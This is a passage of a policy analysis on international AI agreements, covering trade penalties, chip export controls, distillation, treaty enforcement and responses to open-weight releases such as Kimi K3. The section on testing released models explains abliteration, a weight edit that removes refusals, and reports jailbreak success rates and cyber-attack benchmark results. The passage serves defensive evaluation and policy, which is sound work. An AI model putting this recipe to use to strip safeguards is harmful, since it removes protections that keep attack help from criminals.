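The benefit makes joining the better choice however many members the agreement has, but signatories have to provide it to every new member. The penalty burdens signatories less but works only once the agreement has more than five members. An outsider facing two members prefers to stay out, for a payoff of 1.2 rather than 0, while one facing eight prefers to join, for a payoff of 6 rather than 4.8. An agreement that relies on penalties therefore needs large markets among its founders.

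Nordhaus proposes a "climate club" whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, his summary in Issues in Science and Technology, gives results from a model of 15 regions. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 2% tariff was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gain. At $100, even the highest tariff tested, 10%, achieved little.

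A halt to frontier AI is more like the $100 price. If a country sells signatories $500 billion of goods a year, a 2% tariff costs it at most about $10 billion a year. A government that expects AI to determine which countries are powerful will not give up frontier AI to avoid that loss. The same tariff might persuade a country with no frontier developer to accept safety tests.

Nordhaus prefers tariffs because they benefit the country that imposes them, whereas most sanctions hurt both sides. A threat is more credible if carrying it out doesn't hurt the signatories. A ban on selling chips is a weak threat by that standard, because the seller loses the sale.

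### How the Montreal Protocol treated outsiders

The ozone treaty's *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, required members to stop importing the main ozone-damaging chemicals from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting the chemicals to them in 1993. Members also had to refuse new subsidies for selling non-members the equipment to make the chemicals, and discourage sales of the technology. A non-member could avoid the trade bans by supplying data showing that it met the treaty's limits.

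The Montreal Protocol's accounting rules gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. The treaty calculated a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that exports to non-members no longer counted as a deduction from 1993 onwards. A country that kept selling to a non-member therefore used up its own quota.

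The treaty's members took the rules seriously for decades. UNEP records that they found South Korea in breach for exporting 37 tonnes of chemicals in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009 to a country that had not accepted the relevant amendment. South Korea promised to stop, which ended the matter.

The threat of sanctions was credible because it was in the members' interest to carry it out. Without a trade ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and shipped the chemicals back. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that fear of this relocation was the main reason anyone believed the threat.

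By 2009 every country had joined the Montreal Protocol. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023) credits the trade rules, but the treaty had other attractions. Poor countries received money and ten extra years to comply, and the chemical company DuPont had said in 1986 that substitutes for CFCs could be ready within about five years. According to Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about whether the trade bans were mainly meant to recruit members or to stop factories from moving. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries ratified the treaty's amendments faster when they were opening up to trade. This supports the view that the trade rules helped recruit members, but does not prove it.

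Trade bans can also fail. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled two groups of countries with different energy needs and found that an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how much the groups differed. The United States and China differ greatly in what they would lose from a frontier AI agreement, so the Montreal Protocol's success is weak evidence that trade bans would work in their case.

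### What nuclear supplier controls achieved

Nuclear export controls are closer to a chip embargo. Nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Members sell reactors, enrichment equipment and related goods only to buyers that accept conditions such as international inspections.

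North Korea succeeded in building a nuclear bomb partly because it needed little from abroad. Its reactor at Yongbyon resembles a British design from the 1950s and uses natural uranium, which the country mines itself. It also got uranium-enrichment centrifuges from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had copied European designs while working in the Netherlands. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Severe sanctions since then have made the country poorer but have not disarmed it.

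Iran bought from Khan's network too. Supplier controls left it relying on smuggled parts and an old, unreliable type of centrifuge. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked many of its centrifuges. In 2015, Iran accepted strict limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. After the United States left that deal in 2018, Iran enriched far more uranium. It had still not tested a weapon when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025.

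The MIRI team offers Iran and North Korea as examples of how to deal with outsiders. Iran is the better example because nuclear controls helped to delay a determined state for decades, although it made its greatest concessions when other countries offered to lift sanctions. The controls failed in North Korea, and the world has lived with that failure, but a compute cap meant to prevent superintelligence might not survive a single one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the MIRI halt treaty that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired nuclear weapons, having never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

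AI chips are much harder for a country to make domestically than a 1950s reactor was, which favours supplier controls. But unlike enriched uranium, an openly released model can be downloaded by anyone.

### What signatories can offer

The main inducement the MIRI team proposes is access to chips that members can use for permitted purposes while inspectors watch. If signatories set aside 1% of the world's estimated 47 million H100-equivalents for 100 smaller states, each would get 4,700. Together, these chips would be worth about $15 billion at 2025 prices. The supervision would have to be effective, because each state's share would exceed the 4,000 chips that could safely go unsupervised under a two-year cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

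Keeping the chips in a signatory's data centre makes the rules easier to enforce, because the host can cut off a country that breaks them. But the users give up some independence. A government may not want its tax records or hospital data on machines that foreigners run, and may prefer to run an open-weight model on a few chips of its own.

Technical aid would cover the cost of inspections and of using permitted AI in schools, clinics and public offices. Signatories could also pay researchers not to work for outsiders. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $1 million would cost $5 billion a year, and the best would probably want more. Aid also gives a government a reason to hint at an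 AI project so that others will pay it to stop. Barrett's account of the ozone treaty suggests that it would also be difficult to get rich countries to keep paying.

Market access is a relatively inexpensive way to persuade outsiders to join. Signatories could agree that a model tested in one member country can be sold in all of them, so developers would not have to repeat the tests. A model could then be sold in every member country after passing only the weakest agency's tests, so members would need the right to check each other's results.

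### Keeping outsiders' AI services out

An import ban would penalize countries that decline that offer. The MIRI team proposes banning AI services from non-signatory countries, partly to protect signatories' companies from competitors that skip safety work. Those companies would lobby to keep the ban, which makes it credible in the same way as the Montreal Protocol's ban. Their customers would face higher prices and have less choice.

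An import ban would work best against a closed service, because governments can order cloud companies, app stores and payment firms to stop dealing with it. They can stop a bank or a hospital from openly using an open-weight model, but they cannot stop someone from running a copy at home. A developer that gives its model away and earns little abroad would also lose little from a ban. Import bans are therefore weakest against publishers of open-weight models, who can most easily defeat a release rule.

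De Anzizu holds that World Trade Organization rules allow a treaty to restrict trade with outsiders if the restrictions match those on members. Barrett was less sure, and thought the Montreal sanctions clearly discriminated, though no country had challenged them. A release rule can meet de Anzizu's condition by putting foreign and domestic models through the same test. Signatories would find it harder to defend a ban on every model from a non-signatory country, including those that pass.

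Companies in a joint commitment can do less than governments to put pressure on outsiders. If they all refused to supply a competitor, they could face an antitrust case for organizing a boycott, so they would need a government to impose that restriction. They can more safely offer benefits to companies that join, such as warnings about attempts to steal model weights.

### Chip export controls since 2025

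Signatories to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It site would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-signatories, and would normally approve chip sales to each other. They would also need permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, which includes ordinary processors for phones, cars and factory equipment. Few exporting countries could accept losing that much trade, so a workable version would have to cover only AI chips and the equipment for making them.

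The United States already has a narrower policy of restricting chip sales to China, and Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) calls it very successful. The paper cites a study projecting that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens the controls. Chinese AI executives have said that a shortage of chips holds them back. They may well be right, but they also have a motive to say so, because they want Washington to let them buy more.

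The same paper describes large gaps:

- American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.
- DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, according to American officials and press reports.
- Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to the Financial Times. American law at the time covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad.

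$2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s at their 2025 price of about $31,000 each. The real number of chips was probably different, since servers contain other parts and newer chips cost more. But 80,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days, so a single smuggling ring could supply enough hardware to break a compute cap at that level. Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about eight times that of 80,000 H100s.

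Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier only because of these gaps and distillation. That may be true, but it means the controls have not yet produced the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for. The evidence better supports the smaller claim that export controls reduce a country's total compute without keeping any one developer below a threshold. They are therefore more useful for a limit on pace, which depends on total compute, than for a compute cap.

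Closing the gaps requires help from the countries the chips pass through. The treaty on trade in endangered species faced a similar problem when traders sent animals through non-member states to make the sales look legal. According to de Anzizu, members then accepted a non-member's documents only if it had told the treaty's secretariat which authorities issued them. Chip sellers could likewise refuse to ship to a country until it names an agency to check where the chips end up. A group to organize this may be forming. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, a brief summary of a Financial Times report.

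### Making distillation harder

Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that unauthorised distillation is illegal, and wants AI companies to share information about it with each other and with the government. By May 2026 the White House had issued a memo on the subject, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill. A law would help against resellers and others with assets in the United States, but it would do less against a laboratory in Hangzhou unless the government also cut off the laboratory's suppliers.

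This copying is hard to detect because it can look like ordinary use. Suppose a developer collects the ten million answers from the earlier example through 10,000 accounts over 60 days. Each account asks about 17 questions a day, no more than a busy programmer might. Providers can verify customers' identities and look for accounts that share a payment card or ask suspiciously similar questions. Stricter checks slow distillers but also turn away honest customers, especially in countries where people lack the right documents. Sharing customer data between competitors raises privacy and antitrust problems.

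Chip controls offer only limited help. Anthropic says that distillers need a minimum amount of compute. That is true for training a large model, but the small model in the earlier example was trained on sixteen chips in less than a week.

### Forbidding help with banned work abroad

A company could get around a national ban by hiring a researcher in one country to run chips in another. Scher and colleagues would close this gap by requiring each signatory not to assist banned research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, supervising or teaching it, publishing its results, or supplying tools. The MIRI team adds that the duty should still apply to people who move, so a researcher who leaves for a non-signatory country to continue banned work could face arrest.

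American law already contains parts of this. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company may need a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States. Until 1996 the government also used arms export rules to restrict encryption, which it classed as a military item.

Scher and colleagues believe that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Governments could track that many. But a ban on teaching and publishing would also cover the far larger number of people who might publish a useful improvement. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many of them do harmless work with the same methods. The ban would face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where courts have never settled whether the government can treat privately discovered nuclear secrets as classified from the start. Foreign researchers might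 also go home before the ban takes effect, and it would not bind citizens of non-signatory states who already work in those states.

A release rule needs a much narrower duty. Signatories would only have to forbid their citizens and companies from helping anyone publish a model that has not passed the required tests, for example by hosting the file.

### From sanctions to force

If persuasion and export controls fail, the MIRI halt treaty allows signatories to take what the draft on the If Anyone Builds It site calls "Protective Actions". Except in emergencies, a signatory would first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the AI project through cyberattacks, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. The signatory must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians,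 and end the action once the threat is over. The agency's executive council would review each action, but a single state could act before the council agreed.

The draft justifies this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack. Some governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but here the danger would depend on a disputed prediction about what a model might become. Bombing or seizing a data centre in another country would therefore probably be illegal without the Security Council's authorisation. The law on cyber sabotage is less settled, since states disagree about when it counts as force.

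Signatories would promise not to treat such actions as aggression. That promise cannot bind an outsider, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations override those in any other treaty. The Security Council could lawfully authorise force, but any of its five permanent members could veto it. The drafters say they are not experts in international law.

The draft makes the problem worse by defining any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. So a country that never accepted the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could become a target for training a model that would have been ordinary in 2025. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate should rule out an attack here, but the attacking state would be the first to judge whether force met it.

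The risk of war depends mostly on who is outside. If the United States and China both belong, they could probably stop a small state's project with sanctions alone. If China is outside, the target has nuclear weapons, and sabotage could lead it to retaliate against American data centres, power stations or satellites. Barrett's point about credibility applies most strongly in this case. The larger the punishment, the more it hurts those who impose it, so outsiders may not believe the threat.

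Timing limits what force can do even against a weak state. Destroying the chips can stop a training run in progress. After the run ends, the owner can copy the weights to a drive and hide them, so an attack would slow further work without removing the model.

### Do chip controls make China more or less likely to sign?

Anthropic argues that safety talks with China will go best when the United States is far ahead. In a close race, companies have less time for safety tests, and governments fear that any rule will make them lose the lead. Chip export controls would give a leader that has paused development more time to respond to cheating, as in Gan's model. China also wants chips that the United States can supply, which gives the United States valuable leverage in negotiations.

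The opposing argument is that a penalty persuades a country to join only if joining ends the penalty. In the payoff table, joining lowers a country's payoff by 2, so a chip embargo that lowers outsiders' payoffs by 4 should be enough if it ends when China signs. If China expects the embargo to continue, it loses 4 either way and is 2 better off outside. If signing would also fix China in second place, lowering its payoff by another 3, it would lose 5 by joining, and even an embargo that ended when China signed would not be enough.

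Anthropic's paper says a large lead would give the United States leverage over China, but it does not say on what terms Washington would relax the controls. Beijing has called the similar controls in Amodei's pacing plan an attempt at technological domination. Chinese officials have little reason to see the controls as pressure to negotiate unless Washington offers to lift them.

Controls may also weaken future agreements by pushing China to build its own chip industry, which foreign suppliers could neither cut off nor help to monitor. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began and still produces few chips. This is a good reply about total output, but it does not resolve the problem for a compute cap, because Huawei can already supply enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

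Both sides are partly right, and which effect is stronger depends on the terms. Controls can give the United States leverage if it says in advance what China would receive for each step that inspectors can verify, such as declaring its large data centres or testing models before release. Without such terms, controls only slow China down, which may still be worth doing if no agreement is possible.

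Lifting the controls is also risky, because more chips would let China cheat faster during a pause. Washington could reduce this risk by first offering remote use of supervised chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department began to restrict such remote use in November 2026. A host can restore or withdraw that access within a day, whereas chips shipped to China stay there.

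## What signatories can do when an outsider releases a capable model

Nobody can recall published weights, so once an outsider has released a capable model, signatories can only influence who uses it and how much harm it does. Governments had a chance to try this in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on the 16th and promised to publish the weights by the 27th.

### The case of Kimi K3

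K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them on any one word fragment, according to Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*. A user still has to keep the whole file in memory. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, put the file at 1.56 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 20 H100 chips before the model starts running. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that anyone without that much hardware can download K3 but not use it.

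K3 looked level with frontier models on general knowledge, but the test used for the comparison barely distinguishes strong models any more. Moonshot AI reported that K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 92.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the older open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 91.2%.

Hacking tests separated them better. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models reached it on about 20 flaws. In the simulated attack on a company network described earlier, K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3's safeguards did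 not stop it from attempting these attacks.

The security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and got similar results. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 is the first open-weight model to solve a problem in a suite of multi-stage attacks where no publicly evaluated model had solved any until early 2026. K3 solved nothing in the hardest suite, which involves open-ended research into the vulnerabilities of real targets. Both evaluations covered only hacking, so they don't measure K3's usefulness for making biological weapons.

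The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models and improperly using Nvidia chips to build K3, and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist whose members generally cannot buy advanced American technology. Officials also considered the ban on business use that set off the dispute over open weights. Moonshot published the weights on schedule while officials were still debating.

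Most of what Washington did over the next four months affected something other than K3:

- In August it exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary tests.
- In September three security agencies named Moonshot among six Chinese companies linked to large-scale distillation, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*.
- In October the Department of Homeland Security made public an order removing DeepSeek's products, not Moonshot's, from civilian agencies (The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*).
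- In November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips, and six other companies, as Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports.

In response to the DeepSeek order, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China would safeguard its companies' rights and objected to stretching the idea of national security, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. The United States also had reason to fear stronger retaliation, because American arms, car and chip makers depend on Chinese rare earth minerals. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported in June 2026 that the administration had held back from blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid escalation.

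Demand for K3 was so strong that Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups. Chinese models accounted for at least 30% of business use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, every week from February to July. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American use of the service in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Neither figure separates K3 from other models or includes people who run a downloaded copy on their own machines.

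### Testing the model as attackers would use it

Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before it published the weights, which gave testers time to examine the model first. UK AISI and CAISI released their results on July 23, four days before the weights were published. But Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to some of their cyber tests, and testing a hosted model cannot show what it will do after other people modify it.

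Signatories should therefore test again as soon as they have the file, using the versions an attacker would make. One common alteration, called abliteration, requires no further training. Researchers give the model some requests that it refuses and others that it answers, record the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, and take the average difference between the two groups. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction r that marks refusal. They then change each table of weights W that writes into those lists:

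W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

The altered model can no longer write anything along r, so it mostly stops refusing, while its other abilities change little. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic made such a version of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model from August, and found that it still performed most normal tasks. Many attackers would not need to alter the model. In simulated tests described in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple tricks got past the unaltered model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

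A determined attacker would also fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, so testers should do the same with a copy. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before releasing it in 2025.

Testers should also allow for repeated attempts. If K3's one success in ten tries at the simulated company attack reflects its true rate, an attacker who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. Commey reports a British estimate that a run of this length costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so even 20 failures would cost less than $1,000. One success is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but it shows that the attack is possible.

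### What the release adds to existing risk

A dangerous model adds little danger if attackers already have one as good. Commey cites work by Kapoor and colleagues, who argue that evaluators should compare an open model with its substitutes. The difference is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes the harm attackers could do with the models they already have. Different attackers have different models, so the marginal risk varies by attacker.

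GLM-5.2 is a better baseline than the best closed models for judging what criminals gained from K3's release, because anyone with enough chips could already run GLM-5.2 privately. The best closed models are much better at hacking than K3, but their sellers can refuse a criminal's requests and close the account. K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, in the simulated company attack and in Irregular's multi-stage suite, so its release added risk. UK AISI and CAISI judged K3 able to attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once someone had told it to and given it a way in. A state with skilled hackers and its own models gained much less. An amateur without 64 chips also gained little until a cloud company offered K3 for hire.

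K3's marginal risk did not last long. In Anthropic's ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly matching Claude Mythos Preview's 56. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion weights, so it fits in the memory of three H100s when each weight is stored in four bits. Even if signatories had somehow removed every copy of K3 in September, attackers would still have had GLM-5.3, which was better at hacking and easier to run.

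Signatories that compare each release only with the one before could miss a large gain that builds up over several releases. K3 got six steps further into the simulated attack than GLM-5.2. If the next two releases each added another six, the second would reach step 29, about the level of the best closed models in July. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little. Signatories should also compare every release with a fixed baseline, such as the open-weight models available when the agreement began.

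### Choosing measures by whom they reach

If the tests show a real increase in risk, signatories can act against hosts, users, the developer or its government, or they can help the likely victims. Most of these measures do nothing to a criminal who already has the file:

| Measure | Whom it binds or helps | Effect on a criminal who has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on cloud service | Hosts in signatory countries and their customers | Must find chips elsewhere |
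| Bar on government use | Agencies and their contractors | None |
| Ban on business use | Law-abiding companies | None |
| Sanctions | The developer and its suppliers | None, but may delay the next model |
| Notice to the developer's government | A government that can give the developer orders | None once the weights are out |
| Protection of targets | Owners and users of vulnerable systems | More attacks fail |

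**Cloud services** are the best place to act against a model as large as K3, because few people can run it themselves. K3's licence also helps, because it requires any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model. Graham and Xu note that almost every cloud platform is above that threshold, and that this new source of revenue exposes Moonshot to regulation. A government can forbid such agreements, or allow them only if the host monitors its customers for misuse.

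An organised gang could still rent chips and run the model itself. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 64 chips would cost $192 an hour, which a gang planning to rob a bank could afford. The limits would therefore mostly stop amateurs. They would stop fewer amateurs from using GLM-5.3, which needs only a few chips and whose licence lets anyone host it without asking Z.ai.

**Bars on government use** have a different purpose. The Department of Homeland Security was worried that DeepSeek stores its users' data on servers in China, where the authorities could obtain it. This is a good reason to keep officials off DeepSeek's app, but a weaker one to ban a downloaded model, which sends nothing to China when an agency runs it on an isolated machine. The downloaded model could still contain hidden flaws or behaviour that tests would miss.

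The Republican chairs of two House committees want to go much further than the DeepSeek order. Their November report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, makes 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, these would ban all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop companies from using federal cybersecurity grants to buy them.

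The chairmen compare Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American phone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Models could be harder to remove, since a company can alter and rename one and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Uren finds the chairmen's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy", because any AI model might have flaws that are hard to detect. DoorDash, one of the companies the chairmen investigated, already treats everything its models produce as untrusted. Both arguments are partly right, because a power station should avoid a model that it cannot fully check, but a food delivery company has less need for the same precaution.

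### Why a business ban misses criminals

Companies will obey a ban on using a released model, but criminals who break into banks are already committing a more serious crime and would probably ignore it. According to the House chairmen, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A law against South Korean companies using DeepSeek would not have prevented those attacks. An American ban would also leave the model available to everyone outside the United States, as ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argues, and might undo progress in safety talks with Beijing.

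A business ban could help attackers by taking tools away from defenders. After July's break-in, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. Closed models refused to process them because they contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Running it on its own machines also kept the evidence from reaching an outside company. A ban on untested models should at least exempt this kind of use.

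The measure makes more sense if its aim is to avoid dependence. The Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's best models. If it did, a company that had built its products around one could be stuck with an old version. Like the import bans discussed earlier, a ban on untested models would also shield signatory companies from competitors that skip the tests. The ban would cost Moonshot little, though, because companies that run K3 only for themselves pay Moonshot nothing.

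These benefits would come at customers' expense. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to Uren, and Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it less flexibility. Political pressure may lead some companies to stop using Chinese models without a ban. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, a coding company that built its main model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models. Cursor's owner, SpaceX, can offer it the Grok models as a replacement, an option most companies don't have.

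The chairmen therefore also propose a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren thinks this would do more than obstructing Chinese models. It would reduce dependence on China but not misuse, because criminals can download an American model just as easily. The new models would need the same tests before publication as everyone else's.

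### Acting on the developer and its government

Sanctions can delay or weaken a developer's next model, but they don't affect a model it has already published. The effect on the next model is also uncertain. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 while on the Entity List, although it might have moved faster if it had not been on the list. Moonshot may be easier to threaten because many investors would avoid a company under sanctions, and it was preparing to go public in Hong Kong after a final funding round at a reported valuation of about $50 billion.

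In July 2026, American officials threatened Moonshot over alleged copying and its chips. That threat was badly suited to an agreement on releases, because passing a safety test would not have protected the company. Signatories should announce in advance that they will sanction any developer that publishes a model above the danger level without testing it, and that they will lift the sanctions once the developer accepts tests. Developers would then have a reason to hold back a model until it has been tested.

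The developer's own government can do more than foreign sanctions because it can order the developer to stop. Signatories would have to notify that government before the model is published, and the 11 days between K3's launch and release would have been enough time. They could use the channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September. The notice should describe what the model can do and how testers measured it, without including working attacks, and ask for a delay. The export controls that China proposed in October might give Beijing the legal power to order one.

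Beijing has some reason to cooperate, because criminals can use K3 against Chinese banks too. It also has reasons to refuse. American agencies said in September that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns, and a government that values fast progress may not want to hold back a successful company. Sending a notice takes almost no effort, however, and signatories would learn from a refusal how much time they have left to prepare.

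### Giving defenders the strongest models first

If open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, a developer that withholds its best model from the public can give it to defenders during those months. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In one Anthropic test, the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to combine the pieces into a complete attack.

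Anthropic therefore offered Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, whose members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic gave members $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Fasano and colleagues report that the members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Even if they had used every credit, each vulnerability would have cost less than $10,000 in credits to find, excluding the cost of their own staff.

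The head start lasted four to five months, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, so defenders might have expected more time.

Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until the software's maintainer has confirmed and fixed it and users have installed the update. If the fix takes 30 days and installation another 60, defenders with a 137-day head start must find a flaw in the first 47 days to close it before attackers get a similar model. Attackers with a model like GLM-5.3 can also use a published fix to locate the flaw. Defenders therefore need the model as early as possible. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the launch, and Anthropic could perhaps have given the maintainers of the most important software access during part of that time.

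Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender finishes in time. Let μ be the rate at which defenders complete their work, so that they need 1/μ on average. Let λ be the rate at which attackers obtain an equally good model, and τ the length of the defenders' exclusive access. The chance is

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table assumes that attackers need seven months on average. It assumes that defenders need 4.8 months for cyber, which is Commey's illustrative figure, and three years for biology, in line with Dario Amodei's warning in Anthropic's July statement that defences would take years.

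| Exclusive access for defenders | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 1% |
| 4 months | 45% | 8% |
| 12 months | 58% | 14% |
| No end date | 59% | 16% |

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model. On these assumptions, a delay that short protects few people. Extending defenders' access from four months to 12 raises their chance of success in cyber from 45% to 58%, but doubling their speed raises it to 67% with only four months of access. So funding maintainers and automatic updates may help more than a longer delay.

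Two days before K3 appeared, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run with private companies. It is meant to speed up this work by checking AI-discovered flaws and passing the most urgent to the people who can fix them. Gold Eagle was already taking reports, but the announcement gave no repair times.

Membership matters as well as speed, because a small water company lacks the staff to use Mythos Preview and depends on its software suppliers to fix their products. Organisations under attack also need a way around the refusals that Hugging Face met. Commey suggests either a pre-approved model running on the organisation's own machines or an emergency mode in which a provider unlocks a closed model for verified responders and records everything they do.

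Defenders can do far less with early access in biology than in software, because a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics, while a software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight. On the figures in the table, defenders would be too late about five times in six even with permanent exclusive access. Signatories therefore have to rely more on preventing publication, which requires the cooperation of every government with a capable publisher. They can also restrict the materials, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to order to check what customers are buying.

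### Whom withholding delays

Commey's formula comes from a larger model of when withholding does more good than harm. That larger model divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal an AI model, distil it or find a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is cheap and easy. Defenders are scattered across many organisations, and most have no special access.

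Each group gets a substitute for the withheld model at a constant rate, so the chance that it is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). If the developer published the model, everyone would have it at once. Publication therefore adds q·e^(−λt) to a group's expected ability at time t, where q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year:

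| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | About 100 points |

Withholding delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries whenever the adversaries find substitutes faster. But it delays opportunistic attackers most of all, so the table does not settle whether to publish. For that, Commey adds up the consequences over time:

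W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the benefit of access, including privacy and competition, and H is the harm from attacks after allowing for defence. I is a one-off loss from irreversible effects. The discount rate ρ is 0.35 a year, so a harm one year away counts about 70% as much as one today.

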